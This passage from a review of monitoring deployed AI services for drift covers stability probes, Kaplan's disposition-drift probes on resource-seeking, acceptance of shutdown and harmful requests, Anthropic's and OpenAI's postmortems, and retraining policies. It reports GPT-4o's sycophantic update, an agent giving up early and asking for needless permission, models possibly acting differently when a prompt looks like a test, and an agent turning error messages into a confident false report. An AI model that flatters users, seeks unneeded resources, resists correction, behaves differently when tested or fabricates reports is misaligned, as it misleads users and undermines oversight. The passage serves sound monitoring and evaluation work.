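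However, answers to fixed prompts can change even when the model has not. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe Stability Monitor, a tool they run that compares samples of short answers to fixed prompts. When it flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail's staff confirmed that they had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 triggered an alarm. It seems more likely that the service's answers are always unstable than that its model changed every few hours.

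Sensitivity also depends on the kind of change. In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected a new model version or a reduction in numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Ability or style

A confirmed change in a model's answers does not necessarily mean they have become worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou faced this problem in their 2023 paper *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large differences. For example, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

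Chen and his co-authors found this fall by comparing two explicitly different versions, as Chauvin and colleagues point out in their paper on log probabilities. Chishti and colleagues cite it as having happened without any version change, but Chen's study is not evidence of silent drift within a single release.

According to some headlines, ChatGPT was getting stupider. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had started to add formatting marks around its code, so even correct programs failed to run as delivered. In their view, the test had measured a change of style rather than a loss of ability. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

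The objection matters for claims about a model's ability, but a change of style can also break a deployed system. If the refund agent's payment tool expects a bare number, the reply "The refund is £40" will fail even when £40 is the right amount. The shop can score each probe twice, first as the model returned it and then with the formatting removed. If only the first score falls, the style has probably changed, and if both fall, the content has probably got worse.

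### Drift in a model's dispositions

A vendor's update could also make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests while its code and arithmetic stay as good as before. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures such tendencies, which it calls dispositions. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, test whether a model would take resources or access that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 are plainly harmful requests that it should refuse. A separate language model labels the answers, and drift is the change in the share of acceptable ones.

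Kaplan first checked how the readings behaved when nothing had changed by having 40 configurations answer every probe twice. On the questions about resources, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the average difference was only 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had made a simpler check, in which the same version gave different answers when run again in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

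He defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that the test would find 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, with 1.96 needed to reach the 5% significance threshold and another 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time. On the questions about resources, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that gave acceptable answers 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. For harmful requests, where each question has only one wording, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help little, since the judge contributed at most 16% of the variability on the resource questions.

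Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, one model showed no detectable drift on the resource questions as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower than one trained only on correct advice. A shop that tests its agent with full reasoning but shortens the reasoning for customers at busy times could miss such a change.

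A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points. The cause is the same as with request types A and B.

Kaplan did not test a commercial provider's update. His readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers. A hosted service may send requests to different servers, so an outside tester could not confidently attribute a 3-point difference to a change in the model.

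### What 78 questions can detect

Users often complain that a model has become worse since its launch. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, one developer's attempt to check this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The developer first asked the model 2,336 questions from public tests, four times each. On about 97% of them, it was either always right or always wrong. LiveNerf uses 78 questions that the model gets right only some of the time, because these are the most sensitive to a small change, much like prompts to which a model could give either of two replies.

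The model answered 58.4% correctly in the first ten days of measurement, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The changes from the first period, a rise of 0.8 points and a fall of 1.3, are both smaller than their standard error of 1.8 points. The results give no evidence of a decline, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

At the project's 99% confidence level, a measured change has to exceed 2.58 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, to count as significant. A true decline of 3 points would be detected less than one time in five, and a true decline of 4.6 points half the time. NinjaHawk puts the minimum detectable effect for a ten-day window at about 6.6 points, so a fall from 58% to 53% could have gone unnoticed. LiveNerf would need about four times as many answers to halve that minimum, for example by asking 312 questions a day.

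The developer also tested the panel by changing the system on purpose.

| Deliberate change | Accuracy (points, ± standard error) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort from high to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Reasoning effort from high to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | about −23% |

None of these falls in accuracy reached the 99% level, so accuracy did not reliably distinguish Opus 5.5 from its predecessor in the validation test. Answer length changed much more clearly. In the daily measurements, the median length stayed between 588 and 606 tokens, which is better evidence against a quiet cut in reasoning effort than the accuracy figures. An operator can also track answer length in live sessions without labels, although there it also depends on what customers ask.

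An audit of 80 questions, including two that the developer later excluded, found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Choosing questions that a good model sometimes fails tends to select faulty ones. If the key is wrong, a model that learns the right answer loses a point. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged and documented the problems, because removing questions midway would have altered the measurement. The series began about two and a half days after launch, so any earlier change is part of the baseline.

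### Faults that need a real session

More questions would reduce sampling error but would not reveal faults that short prompts never trigger. LiveNerf does not directly test long conversations or coding agents. The caching bug in Claude Code, for example, affected only sessions that had once sat idle, so a test that ends after one answer could not have detected it.

The refund agent's double payments, which happen after the payment tool times out, are the same kind of problem. If the nightly probes use a test version of the tool that never times out, every probe will pass while some customers receive two refunds. The model's logprobs will not change either, because the fault is outside the model. This case falls in the upper right cell of the table, and an operator who took that cell to mean "the customers have changed" would look for the cause in the wrong place.

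A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Two language models rated how likely Kaplan's probes were to come from a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. He found no sign that this affected his results, but he could not rule it out.

The shop can make its probes more realistic by replaying recorded sessions, including some with 40 messages, an hour's pause or a failed tool call. A replay is realistic only until the agent's reply differs from the recorded one, because after that the recorded customer may answer a question the agent never asked. Rare conditions are also hard to cover by sampling. If a fault occurs only under a condition found in one session in 1,000, a random sample of 50 sessions each night will include that condition about once in 20 nights. A live log of 10,000 sessions a week will contain about ten cases.

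## What monitoring caught and missed in commercial AI services

A shop that checks 500 sessions a week will miss small faults because it has too little data. Companies with millions of users have far more data but also miss faults. Two Anthropic postmortems (reports that a company writes after an incident) describe six faults in detail, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one more. User complaints prompted the investigations that uncovered all six of Anthropic's faults.

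| Fault and cause | Onset | First signal, and who noticed | Internal measures | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers (routing error) | 5 August 2025 | Users complained in early August | Evaluations missed the decline | 30 days to the first fix |
| Anthropic: stray characters in answers (server misconfiguration) | 25 August 2025 | Users complained more often in late August | Evaluations missed the decline | 8 days |
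| Anthropic: probable words dropped (compiler fault) | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Engineers noticed it in one model, users in another | Evaluations missed the decline | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Anthropic: less reasoning by default (deliberate change) | 4 March 2026 | Users complained soon afterwards | Slightly lower scores, much shorter waits | 34 days |
| Anthropic: earlier reasoning discarded (caching bug) | 26 March 2026 | Users complained of forgetfulness | Code reviews and tests passed | 15 days |
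| Anthropic: shorter answers (prompt change) | 16 April 2026 | Engineers found it while investigating complaints | First tests passed, a broader one fell by 3% | 4 days |
| OpenAI: flattering answers (training update) | 24 April 2025 | Expert testers had doubts before launch, then users reacted | Offline tests and user trials looked good | 3 days to a first remedy, 5 to full rollback |

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

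On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Some users complained, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

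By then two other faults were active. A server misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so the answer to an English question could contain Thai characters. A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

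A hypothetical example shows why the routing error was hard to detect at first. Suppose that requests normally fail 2% of the time and misrouted ones fail 20% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate is 2.14%, and with 16% misrouted it is 4.9%. An alarm on the overall rate would take a very long time to detect the rise to 2.14%, because the delay grows steeply as changes get smaller. Operators could see the difference between 2% and 20% by charting each type of server separately, but only if the log records which server answered.

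The errors also clustered, because once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one misrouted message, while others noticed nothing. Because of this clustering, the routing error, like the refund agent's stale cache, would count as structural drift for a reliability model that treats requests as independent.

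Anthropic gives several reasons for its slow response. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished program will pass if the model corrects a mistake along the way, even though the user had to wait for the correction. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change, because the company had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

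The company has since developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and it now tests for unexpected characters before deployment. It also promised to run continuous evaluations on its production systems and to build faster tools for investigating feedback. Testing in production is the most relevant of these measures to the routing error, because a test sent straight to the correct server could never reveal that error.

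### Staggered changes to Claude Code

The three faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and related products. The API was unaffected, so fixed probes sent directly to the model would not have detected them.

Anthropic's internal tests detected the effect of the first change, which made medium effort the default. Users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting on most tasks. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff. Users were less willing to accept the worse results than the company had been.

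The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Cache misses may have been a simpler signal. Each time the bug discarded earlier reasoning, the next request no longer matched the stored copy of the conversation (a cache miss), so the system had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. An operator can count cache misses without labels, and comparing sessions with and without a long break might have exposed the bug.

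The prompt change passed several weeks of internal testing before its release on 16 April, and the 3% drop mentioned earlier was discovered only during the investigation. The LiveNerf figures in the last section show that a drop of about this size is easy to miss even with a few thousand answers.

Together, these changes looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation". The next table uses invented figures to show how abrupt changes can produce this impression. It assumes that lower effort and the prompt change each add one percentage point to the failure rate, and that the caching bug adds five.

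| Period in 2026 | Default effort, short sessions (60% of users) | Default effort, long breaks (20%) | High effort by choice, long breaks (20%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 4 to 25 March | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 26 March to 6 April | 3% | 8% | 7% | 4.8% |
| 7 to 9 April | 2% | 7% | 7% | 4.0% |
| 10 to 15 April | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 16 to 19 April | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |

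The overall rate gets worse in stages over a month, returns to its original level in two steps, and then rises again. Users would have disagreed about when the trouble began and whether it had ended. In practice, the dates varied even more because the caching bug affected a session only after it had been idle for over an hour. A gradual overall decline can therefore consist entirely of sudden changes. Splitting the log by effort setting and length of break would show when each step occurred.

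### What one customer's logs showed

In early April, before Anthropic published its findings, Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of her own logs. According to InfoQ (2026), it covered 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. The agent had shifted from studying the code first to editing first. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times it read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.

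Laurenzo also counted how often an automatic check caught the agent giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. TechRadar reports that these violations rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. The zero is informative only if the check was already running then.

These counts don't require anyone to judge whether the code was right. They also fit the kind of reliability model described earlier. If the agent reads at least once before each edit, a Markov chain can represent the fall from 6.6 reads to 2 as a change in one parameter, the probability of moving from reading to editing, which rises from about 15% to 50%.

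Her explanation was more open to dispute than her counts. She reported that the model's reasoning had become shallower and blamed "the Feb updates" in the title of her complaint, as quoted in VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that a setting introduced in February hides the reasoning from the user's screen but does not reduce it. If the saved session files also omit the hidden reasoning, an outside analyst cannot tell from them whether the model is reasoning less or less of its reasoning is being recorded.

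Cherny's objection does not affect the counts of tool calls, which do not depend on visible reasoning. The postmortem later supported part of Laurenzo's account. Anthropic had lowered the default effort on 4 March, and Claw Times dates the first violations to after 8 March. But all three changes came after February, so the postmortem does not confirm a decline that began that month. InfoQ finds that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's findings, although the postmortem does not verify every claim.

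An outside customer could therefore detect a change in behaviour and roughly date it, but lacked the information to identify its cause. The delay in confirming the problem alienated users. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

### An update that passed because users liked it

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was more sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

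The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were worried mainly about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not include a sycophancy test. The company released the update because of the positive reactions from users.

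Adding participants to the A/B test would not have fixed it, because flattery tends to win approval, and a measure of approval can improve as the fault gets worse. Counting complaints about the refund agent would miss overpayments for the same reason. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

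In a blog post about the case, Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The criticism is fair for this release, but it doesn't show how much weight testers' impressions deserve in general. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers felt that something was slightly off each time, the feeling would have been a poor guide. The interviewing agent discussed earlier offers some independent support for listening to testers, because a general impression also picked up a decline there that a detailed checklist missed.

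OpenAI recognised the problem from usage data and feedback within three days of the launch. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The problem was easier to diagnose than Anthropic's because OpenAI had released a single update over two days, which made that update the obvious likely cause. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

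### Failures missing from the public record

These cases may make monitoring look worse than it is, because companies have little reason to publicise a fault that an alarm caught in ten minutes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) is a rare internal record from Microsoft. It analyses all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models. Automatic alerts detected 115 of them, or 74%, before any customer reported a problem. Three quarters of the April incidents were over within about 32 hours, and three quarters of the May incidents within about 49 hours.

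But every one of those 156 incidents came with an error code, most often a general server error, and ordinary monitoring is designed to detect such failures. A reply that flatters the user or loses an earlier line of reasoning is logged as a successful response. The Microsoft figures therefore indicate how well alarms work on visible breakdowns, but cannot be used to estimate how often they catch a decline in quality. The underlying data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the classification.

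A second bias works in the opposite direction. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that serve language models, argues that silent failures are under-represented in postmortems because most operators cannot detect them. If both arguments are right, the public record consists mainly of faults that alarms missed and users eventually noticed. It omits faults that alarms caught quickly and faults that nobody has found.

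Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, deliberately applied a similar filter, including only incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent and documented 22 such incidents over eight weeks. They had lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the agent's output discovered roughly 70% of them. In one case, error messages ended up in the material for a daily summary, and the language model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The 70% figure covers only failures that had already escaped the tests in a system with one operator, so it does not estimate how often monitoring fails in general.

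### The "Evaluation Blindness" catalogue

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) is the broadest attempt to count such failures. A system is "evaluation-blind" to a failure if every measurement in use looks the same as it would in a healthy system. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a missing monitor would have caught. The stray characters in Claude's answers are a clear example of the second kind, since Anthropic could add a check for them afterwards.

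Of the 50 incidents that the abstract calls real-world, 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and press reports, and 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns in companies. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert went off and somebody found the problem through an audit, manual review or complaint. Five of those 19 belong to a category of failed evaluations that is silent by definition. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31 (45%). Both figures describe failures serious enough to reach a court, a regulator or the press.

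Bajaj also gives a median detection time for each category, from 2 hours for infrastructure failures to 720 hours for failed evaluations. These times are much less reliable than the categories. Bajaj assigned them without describing a method, and many are round numbers of days or weeks. A second annotator agreed with Bajaj's category for all 20 incidents in a sample, but did not check the times.

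The catalogue lists an unannounced change in GPT-4 in March 2023 as detected after 168 hours, exactly a week, but outsiders cannot know when an unannounced change began and so cannot time its detection. The median detection time of 2 hours for infrastructure rests on four public incidents that all became visible quickly, whereas Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025 lasted between 8 days and a month. The bibliography also lists Wu's paper under a different title and different authors, another reason to check the catalogue's entries before relying on them.

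An operator can measure its own monitoring more directly by causing faults on purpose. For every new check, Wu requires someone to introduce the fault it should detect, confirm that the alarm goes off, and then reverse the change. In one such trial the alarm did not go off, which led to the discovery that 67 existing checks had been running empty code, and passing, for months. The refund shop could do the same in a test copy of its system by making the payment tool time out after sending the money. If the double refund triggers no alarm, the shop has found a gap before any customer is paid twice.

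## Choosing the correction after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator may need to change the agent, the model of its reliability, or both. When the refund agent's failure rate jumps from 2% to 6%, forgetting older sessions brings the model's estimate close to the new rate within a few thousand sessions, but customers still receive wrong refunds. If engineers repair the agent and nobody updates the model, the estimate describes the agent as it was before the repair.

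### What each correction can repair

| Correction | What it changes | A problem it can repair | A problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep updating | Numbers in the reliability model | An estimate of 2% after the rate has risen to 6% | The wrong refunds themselves |
| Recalibrate | Stated confidence, or the threshold for acting alone | An agent that is right in 85% of the cases it rates at 95% | Confidence that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones |
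| Retrain | The model's weights | Customers who describe damage in unfamiliar ways | A lookup tool that returns the wrong order |
| Replace one part | A prompt, tool or other component | A prompt that lacks the photograph rule | A fault in another part |
| Redefine the variables | States and relations in the reliability model | A chain with no path for double refunds | The payment tool that causes them |
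| Roll back | The whole release | A vendor's update that harms type B | A new refund policy |

Recalibration adjusts the agent's stated probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The operator can also raise the confidence the agent needs before it acts alone, which sends more cases to employees. Neither step improves the agent's answers.

The shop rents its model, so it may be able to retrain it only through a fine-tuning service from the vendor. It can roll back only if the vendor still offers the old version. Rolling back requires no diagnosis, so it is the quickest way to limit harm when a release is the obvious cause, as with OpenAI's flattering model.

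A small experiment can narrow the choice. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, recommends fitting a small "shadow" model to recent data and comparing its predictions with those of the deployed model. If the shadow model predicts clearly better, retraining should help. If both predict badly, the fault may lie in the input features, the labels or the data pipeline, and retraining would probably reproduce it. Both would also predict badly if the cases had become harder, so this result does not prove that anything is broken.

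### Recalibrating or retraining under yearly shift

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these options on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and followed it through nine yearly windows. To recalibrate, they fitted a curve that mapped the model's predicted risks to the previous year's default rates. To retrain, they fitted a new model to the previous three years of loans. A selective policy could do either, both or nothing, depending on how far borrowers' characteristics had shifted and whether performance had crossed an alarm level.

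In the table, ranking is the chance that a borrower who defaulted had a higher predicted risk than one who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the sum of the average yearly changes in ranking and calibration error. A retraining costs 5 units and a recalibration costs 1.

| Policy | Ranking | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
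|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Selective policy | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Recalibration cut the calibration error by about a quarter, nearly as much as retraining did, at a fifth of the cost. It did not improve the ranking of borrowers, because the recalibration curve cannot reverse the model's ordering of two borrowers when that ordering is wrong. A lender who sets interest rates from predicted risk might therefore manage with recalibration, while one who approves only the safest half of applicants would need to retrain. Yearly recalibration also made performance less steady, which Rahman and Tabassum attribute to fitting a flexible curve to one year's data at a time.

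The researchers favour the selective policy, which had the lowest volatility and kept much of the gain in ranking, but the evidence that it is steadier is weak. They tried 69 combinations of thresholds on the same nine years and kept one that minimised volatility within a cost limit, which biased the comparison in its favour. The confidence intervals of all four policies also overlap widely, and the intervals themselves are doubtful. The interval for no action runs from 0.033 to 0.078, which excludes the observed volatility of 0.032. The resampling used to calculate the intervals drew years in random order, which can put distant years side by side and exaggerate the changes between them.

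The cost comparison also needs a correction. The selective policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which costs 7 units at the stated rates. The reported 12 makes sense only if it includes the initial training. No policy both retrained and recalibrated every year, so the study doesn't measure what the combination adds. Because a loan can default years after it is issued, a real lender would have had to wait longer for complete labels than the yearly schedule assumes.

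### A retraining loop that reacted too late

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested automatic retraining under a plan registered before the first trial run. The model assigned each short user request to one of five intents and gave a probability. It acted alone when that probability exceeded a threshold and otherwise passed the request to a person. The target was for at least 95% of the decisions it made alone to be right.

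The retraining loop used Beta counts with forgetting, and had three steps:

1. Audit 5% of the decisions the model makes alone. Start retraining when the probability that their accuracy is below 95% reaches 99%.
2. Compare the old and new models on recent labelled requests where only one of them is right. Deploy the new model if it is probably better.
3. Choose a new threshold from recent labels.

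Each simulated stream had 9,000 requests, with one change somewhere between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. Depending on the stream, requests on unfamiliar topics arrived, the language changed from Portuguese to English, or two pairs of intents swapped labels, which is a concept shift. Without intervention, the accuracy of the decisions the model made alone fell by 6.0 points with new topics and 9.5 points with swapped labels, but barely changed with the new language.

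Each wrong decision carried a penalty of 10 units, and each audit and each request passed to a person carried a penalty of 1. The table shows the average penalty per request and the share of 500-request windows after the change with accuracy below 95%.

| Policy | Cost, new topics | Cost, new language | Cost, swapped labels | Below 95%, new topics | Below 95%, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
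| Bayesian loop | 0.764 | 0.402 | 0.825 | 86% | 93% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 0.720 | 0.466 | 0.806 | 83% | 62% |
| Recalibrate only | 0.742 | 0.406 | 0.781 | 57% | 38% |
| Reset the threshold every window | 0.668 | 0.413 | 0.773 | 37% | 21% |
| No action | 0.920 | 0.427 | 0.883 | 94% | 96% |

Under the plan, the loop would count as useful only if it cost less than the best rival from the tuning runs in at least two of the three kinds of stream. That rival retrained every 3,000 requests, and the loop cost less only when the language changed, because it avoided retraining a model that still worked. When the model did get worse, the loop typically started retraining about 1,900 requests after new topics arrived and 2,800 after the labels swapped. Each window had only about 25 audits, which would contain about one error at 95% accuracy and two or three at 90%, so the loop needed many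 windows to reach 99% certainty.

The main analysis treated retraining as free. When Brom charged 50 units per retraining, the loop was no longer detectably more expensive than the fixed schedule in any stream.

Resetting the threshold worked best when the model got worse. It passed more requests to people and left the model's answers unchanged. It needed 302 labels per 1,000 requests with new topics and 572 with swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for the loop. Its success is an exploratory finding because this policy had come last in the tuning runs, which used shorter streams. Even with this policy, 37% of the windows with new topics stayed below the target, and Brom concludes that a person should decide what to do about the model after a change of this size.

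In further runs, the results of recalibration depended heavily on how quickly the policy discounted old data. The policy tracked accuracy separately for each level of confidence, and at first multiplied its old counts by 0.90 per window. Lowering this factor to 0.80 halved the memory from about ten windows to five. The share of windows below the target then fell from 57% to 26% with new topics and from 38% to 22% with swapped labels. The total cost fell slightly in both cases, but rose by 0.011 to 0.013 per request in streams where the model had not got worse.

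The loop was weakest at choosing a new threshold, because most of its recent labels came from requests the model had passed to people, and those requests are harder than average. A shop would make a similar mistake if it recalibrated its refund agent on complaints.

### When retraining is worth its cost

Brom's loop retrained when it was nearly certain that accuracy had fallen, whatever the delay cost. In *Learning Debt and Cost-Sensitive Bayesian Retraining* (2026), Katz, who works at Airbnb, derives the required certainty from costs instead. Let p be the probability that the deployed model is out of date, A the loss from an unnecessary retraining, and B the loss from keeping an outdated model for one more period. Retraining now has an expected loss of (1 − p)A and waiting has an expected loss of pB, so the operator should retrain when

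p > A / (A + B).

If an unnecessary retraining costs twice as much as a week with an outdated model, the operator should retrain once p, the probability that the model is outdated, exceeds two thirds. This formula assigns no cost to a necessary retraining. Katz's companion essay uses a simpler rule, p > A/B, where A is the cost of any retraining, necessary or not, and B is the loss from leaving an outdated model in place until the next intervention. In the essay's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day. Retraining then pays for itself after two days if the model is certainly outdated, and after four days if the probability is 50%.

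Katz estimates p by keeping a second copy of the model that updates continuously and measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its parameter distribution and that of the deployed copy. He calls this divergence learning debt. In simulations of 200 periods, he compared his rule with a fixed schedule of retraining every ten periods and with a CUSUM alarm on the difference in predictive scores between the two copies. The CUSUM alarm used a single fixed threshold that did not depend on the costs. He tested 24 combinations of cost ratio and shift probability for each kind of change.

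| Kind of change | Combinations in which Katz's rule beat the schedule | Combinations in which it beat CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change in a coefficient | 15 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Gradual drift | 24 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Change in variance | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The more elaborate rule beat CUSUM in only 26 of 72 combinations, mostly where unnecessary retraining carried little penalty. A version that used indirect diagnostics instead of the exact divergence did far worse, and beat even the fixed schedule in only 14 of 72. Operators of language-model agents cannot compute the exact divergence, so a fixed-threshold CUSUM on prediction scores is the better starting point for them.

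Katz also applied the rule in hindsight to 104 weeks of Airbnb data on how far ahead guests book. On 26 January 2024, a change in payment policy shifted bookings towards nearer dates. Under the existing six-month schedule, the next retraining was on 28 June. The rule would have triggered retraining on 8 March, 16 weeks earlier.

Katz assigned a penalty of a third of a unit to each week with an outdated model and two thirds to each unnecessary retraining. The schedule led to 22 weeks with an outdated model and three unnecessary retrainings, for a total penalty of 22/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 9.33. The rule led to six weeks with an outdated model and two unnecessary retrainings, for a total of 6/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3.33.

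This comparison covers only one shock and one competing method. The backtest did not include CUSUM, which had done well in the simulations. Airbnb also knew when it had changed its payment policy, so a rule to review the model a few weeks after every policy change might have worked just as well.

### Refitting only the last layer

Retraining usually means fitting the whole model again, but sometimes refitting one part is enough. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that predict whether a robot's current attempt at a task will fail. Developers normally train such a monitor once and leave it unchanged. Moving its alarm threshold changes how often it raises an alarm, but no threshold can separate failing attempts from successful ones if the failures no longer score higher.

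Their monitor is a small neural network that reads the internal activations of the robot's control model. After deployment, all its layers stay fixed except the last, which multiplies a list of features z by a list of weights w to give a risk score. When run number e ends, the monitor chooses the w that minimises

Σ ρ^(e−k) × (average over run k of (outcome − w·z)²) + a × (distance between w and w₀)².

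The sum is over all runs k so far, and the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The factor ρ discounts old runs, w₀ is the original set of weights, and a determines how strongly the formula pulls w towards w₀. Another small penalty discourages large weights. The monitor therefore starts out like the original and moves away from it as outcomes accumulate.

A separate rule adjusts the alarm threshold only after successful runs, since only those can produce a false alarm. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance out when one success in ten triggers an alarm.

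The researchers changed the light, objects, camera position or other conditions in five simulated test suites without telling the monitor. Refitting improved the monitor's ranking of failures in four of them, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain on the main test was 0.030, and its 95% interval just reached zero. The researchers then replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms under four control models, switching without notice to a new task and a new version of the control model.

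| Monitor after a switch | Ranking of failures |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.536 |
| Complete refit, given the exact time of the switch | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| Last layer refitted after every run | 0.656 |

In the first ten runs after a switch, the refitted monitor did no better than the fixed one. By runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71, compared with 0.51. Forgetting contributed almost nothing to the improvement in simulation, since removing the discount changed the results by at most 0.004. In Brom's experiment, faster forgetting had helped a great deal. The results may differ because a robot monitor's 130 features make it possible to distinguish old conditions from new ones, which can't be done with a single accuracy figure for each confidence level.

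Updating did not always help. On the real robots' first task, before anything had changed, the refitted monitor did worse than the fixed one, averaging 0.56 against 0.62. In the fifth simulated suite, which used a control model the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, updating gave no clear benefit. When light and objects changed together, 19% to 37% of successful runs triggered a false alarm, against a target of 10%. A simpler version without the pull towards the original weights did slightly better in four of the five simulated suites, but worse on the real runs, where outcomes were scarce.

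Jadhav and colleagues have not yet run the monitor on a live robot. Their method also assumes that the outcome of each run is known as soon as it ends, which is often realistic for a robot arm but rarely for a refund. Refitting the last layer also cannot create a feature that the earlier layers do not supply. If failures start to depend on something the features do not capture, the monitor has the same limit as any other model with a fixed structure.

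### Repairing part of a decision tree

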